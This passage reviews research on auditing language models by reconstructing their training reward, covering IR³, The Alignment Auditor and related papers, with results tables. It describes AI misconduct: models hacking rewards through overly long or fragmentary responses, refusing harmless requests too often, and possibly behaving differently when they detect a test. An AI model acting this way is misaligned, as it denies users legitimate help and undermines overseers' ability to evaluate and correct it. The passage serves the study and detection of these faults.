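The third step uses about 100 to 500 responses already known to be hacked. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues calculate the average contribution $\omega_i f_i$ to the reward on those responses. They flag the feature if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual contribution. For example, they would flag a feature that usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but averages 0.9 on the hacked responses, because 0.9 is 2.3 standard deviations above 0.2.

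The constant for each prompt weakens this comparison. In the first step, the network can add, say, 1 point to every response to a medical question without changing which response it picks. If most of the hacked examples are answers to medical questions, a feature that only detects medical subjects could then look like a cause of hacking. The paper's significance test wouldn't catch this, because it compares the hacked examples with random ones. An auditor could avoid the problem by comparing hacked and ordinary responses to the same prompts.

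### How well the reconstruction works

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against five known reward models, then tried to recover each reward from 50,000 comparisons. In the introduction, they claim a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every case, but their results table lists rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of pairs. Results were similar when the network's features came from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

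They also trained a new copy of the baseline on the recovered reward, which is a harder test because optimisation can exploit small errors. The table compares three ways of reproducing the trained model, with the baseline and the trained model itself for reference:

| Model | True reward | Share of comparisons won against the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the trained model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% |
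| Training on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the recovered reward reproduced about 94% of the gain in true reward. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, did slightly better but doesn't produce a separate reward for the auditor to examine. The paper also reports how far apart the models' probabilities are, but those figures differ tenfold between tables for what seem to be the same settings, so they are hard to use.

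A good match in behaviour is only weak evidence about the reward's individual parts. Tests for reward hacking examine those parts more directly. Beigi and colleagues used three kinds: a synthetic case with separate proxy and true rewards, overly long responses, and refusals of harmless requests. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random hacked response above a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

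| Kind of hacking | Reward model's score | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excess length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excess caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features are clearly the best of the three, but the comparison favours them because only they use the labelled hacked examples. A better comparison would be with an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples, but the paper doesn't report one. If that classifier did as well, an auditor wouldn't need the recovered reward to detect hacking, though it could still help explain it.

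Even 0.88 may not be enough to find rare faults. A detector at that level might catch 80% of hacked responses while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. If 10 of 1,000 responses were hacked, it would flag 8 of those and 198 ordinary ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. It would be more useful for deciding which responses to read first.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty on the flagged features. Its refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, on harmful ones. The best competing method reduced the refusal rate on harmless requests to 14.5%. This is good evidence that the flagged features, taken together, are related to excessive caution.

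### Many rewards, or a few named features

The network in IR³ returns one reward, although others may fit almost as well. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Insights from the Inverse*, which used two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, then fitted a linear reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. For the smaller model, eight rewards from different stages of the fit performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text.

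The accuracy is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the examples. In a preliminary demonstration, they paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic responses from the earlier one. A reward fitted to such pairs would penalise toxicity even if training had changed nothing. An auditor should instead take random responses from both models. In the main experiments, accuracy fell to 50% for a smaller model whose training had gone badly, so the fit depended to some extent on the model's behaviour. But the reward inferred for the larger model still reached 89% accuracy, although training had hardly changed that model, lowering its probability of toxic output on one benchmark from 23.7% to 22.2%.

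The features were also hard to interpret. They were the language model's internal numbers, which generally have no clear human meaning, although Joselowitz and colleagues say that each feature has one.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. They treat the trained model as a noisy source of preferences that is in effect Boltzmann-rational when it compares two responses. They tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, again mainly on toxicity. Several authors worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

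For Llama-3.2-1B, the average reward scored the trained model's response above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs. Toxicity alone may not account for this. The baselines gave toxic responses to at most about 26% of high-risk prompts, so a reward that detected only toxic responses and ranked the other pairs at random would be right in about 63% of pairs at best. The rest could come from finer differences in toxicity or from changes in style unrelated to the developer's aim, since a reward fitted to the difference between two models also captures the side effects of training.

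Bou and colleagues fit the distribution in five rounds, each starting from the result of the last, and report that this makes the reward much less ambiguous. Their measure of spread, the logarithm of a determinant, falls from -196 with one round to -897 with five. This measure adds up over every weight, so if there is one weight for each of the 2,048 internal numbers that Llama-3.2-1B uses, the typical variance of a weight fell by only 29%. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same result whether the same data came in one batch or five, so the improvement must come from extra data or from the approximation they used.

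They also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether uncertainty about the reward could identify the affected responses. It identified them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier, but toxicity classifiers aren't designed to detect the effects of irrelevant keywords. The uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data, as we would expect from a linear reward. A simple measure of that distance might therefore work just as well without inferring any reward.

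The most useful check was to train a model on the inferred reward and read what it wrote. A model trained on the reward from the first round of fitting hacked it by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. The problem disappeared with rewards from later rounds. An auditor can run the same test on a small model, and a failure will often be obvious from reading the responses.

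Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, had a similar failure but could trace it to a named feature. Their reward uses eight features chosen in advance: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and length. A classifier learns to distinguish example responses from those of the model being trained, and responses more like the examples earn more reward. The examples came from other language models, not from humans as the title suggests, and the method is meant for training a model rather than auditing one.

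The fitted rewards for adult and child users both increased with response length. Training with these rewards held fixed raised the average response from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged 532. For adults, the two terms that involve only length give a 1,480-token response about ten times the odds of being an example that they give a 574-token one. Refitting the reward as the model changed kept responses near 648 tokens. The model trained with refitting also won 85.8% of comparisons with the original model, against 58.1% for the model trained with fixed rewards.

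Choosing the features in advance made this problem easy to spot, but the reward is still not simple. Its 44 terms include squares and products of the eight features, so the effect of length also depends on the other features. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores have clear names but are hard to interpret, because another language model produces them and may score long answers higher. A fault that isn't one of the eight features, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, can appear in the reward only indirectly.

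### Faults the audit doesn't look for

IR³ can find features that resemble a known fault, but it needs examples of hacking, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge limits its use against unexpected faults. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* starts without such examples. It trains one model to find responses that exploit the reward model, and another to recognise them from the reward model's internal numbers. An outside auditor usually doesn't have the reward model, but could try the same search on a recovered reward. Some of the exploits would only reflect errors in the recovered reward, like the fragments above, so the auditor would have to check whether the audited language model ever produces anything similar.

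Rare behaviour may not appear in the sample. If a model does something harmful in one of 100,000 responses, a random sample of 50,000 has only about a 39% chance of containing at least one case, and one case is unlikely to change the fitted reward. Behaviour that depends on an unusual prompt is even harder to find, because more samples from ordinary prompts won't reveal it. An auditor could include rare and high-risk prompts and report their results separately, so that results from ordinary conversations don't obscure them.

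A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. The log-ratio would then correctly describe how training changed its behaviour on tests, but not its behaviour with users. Prompts from real use would reduce this risk, if the auditor can get them with permission. The auditor could also fit one reward to obvious tests and another to realistic prompts on the same subjects. A clear difference between the two rewards would be a warning sign, but agreement wouldn't rule out the problem, since the model might detect that both sets are tests.

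A feature's label can be wrong even when its number is right. Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o, another language model, name each flagged feature from the 100 passages in the hacked examples that activated it most, so the labels may not describe what the features do elsewhere. A feature labelled "unnecessary caveats" might respond to any expression of doubt, including a warning that a drug could be dangerous. Penalising the feature could then make the model overconfident. To check the label, an auditor can collect new responses with necessary and unnecessary caveats and see which ones activate the feature, then delete the caveats and see whether the activation falls.
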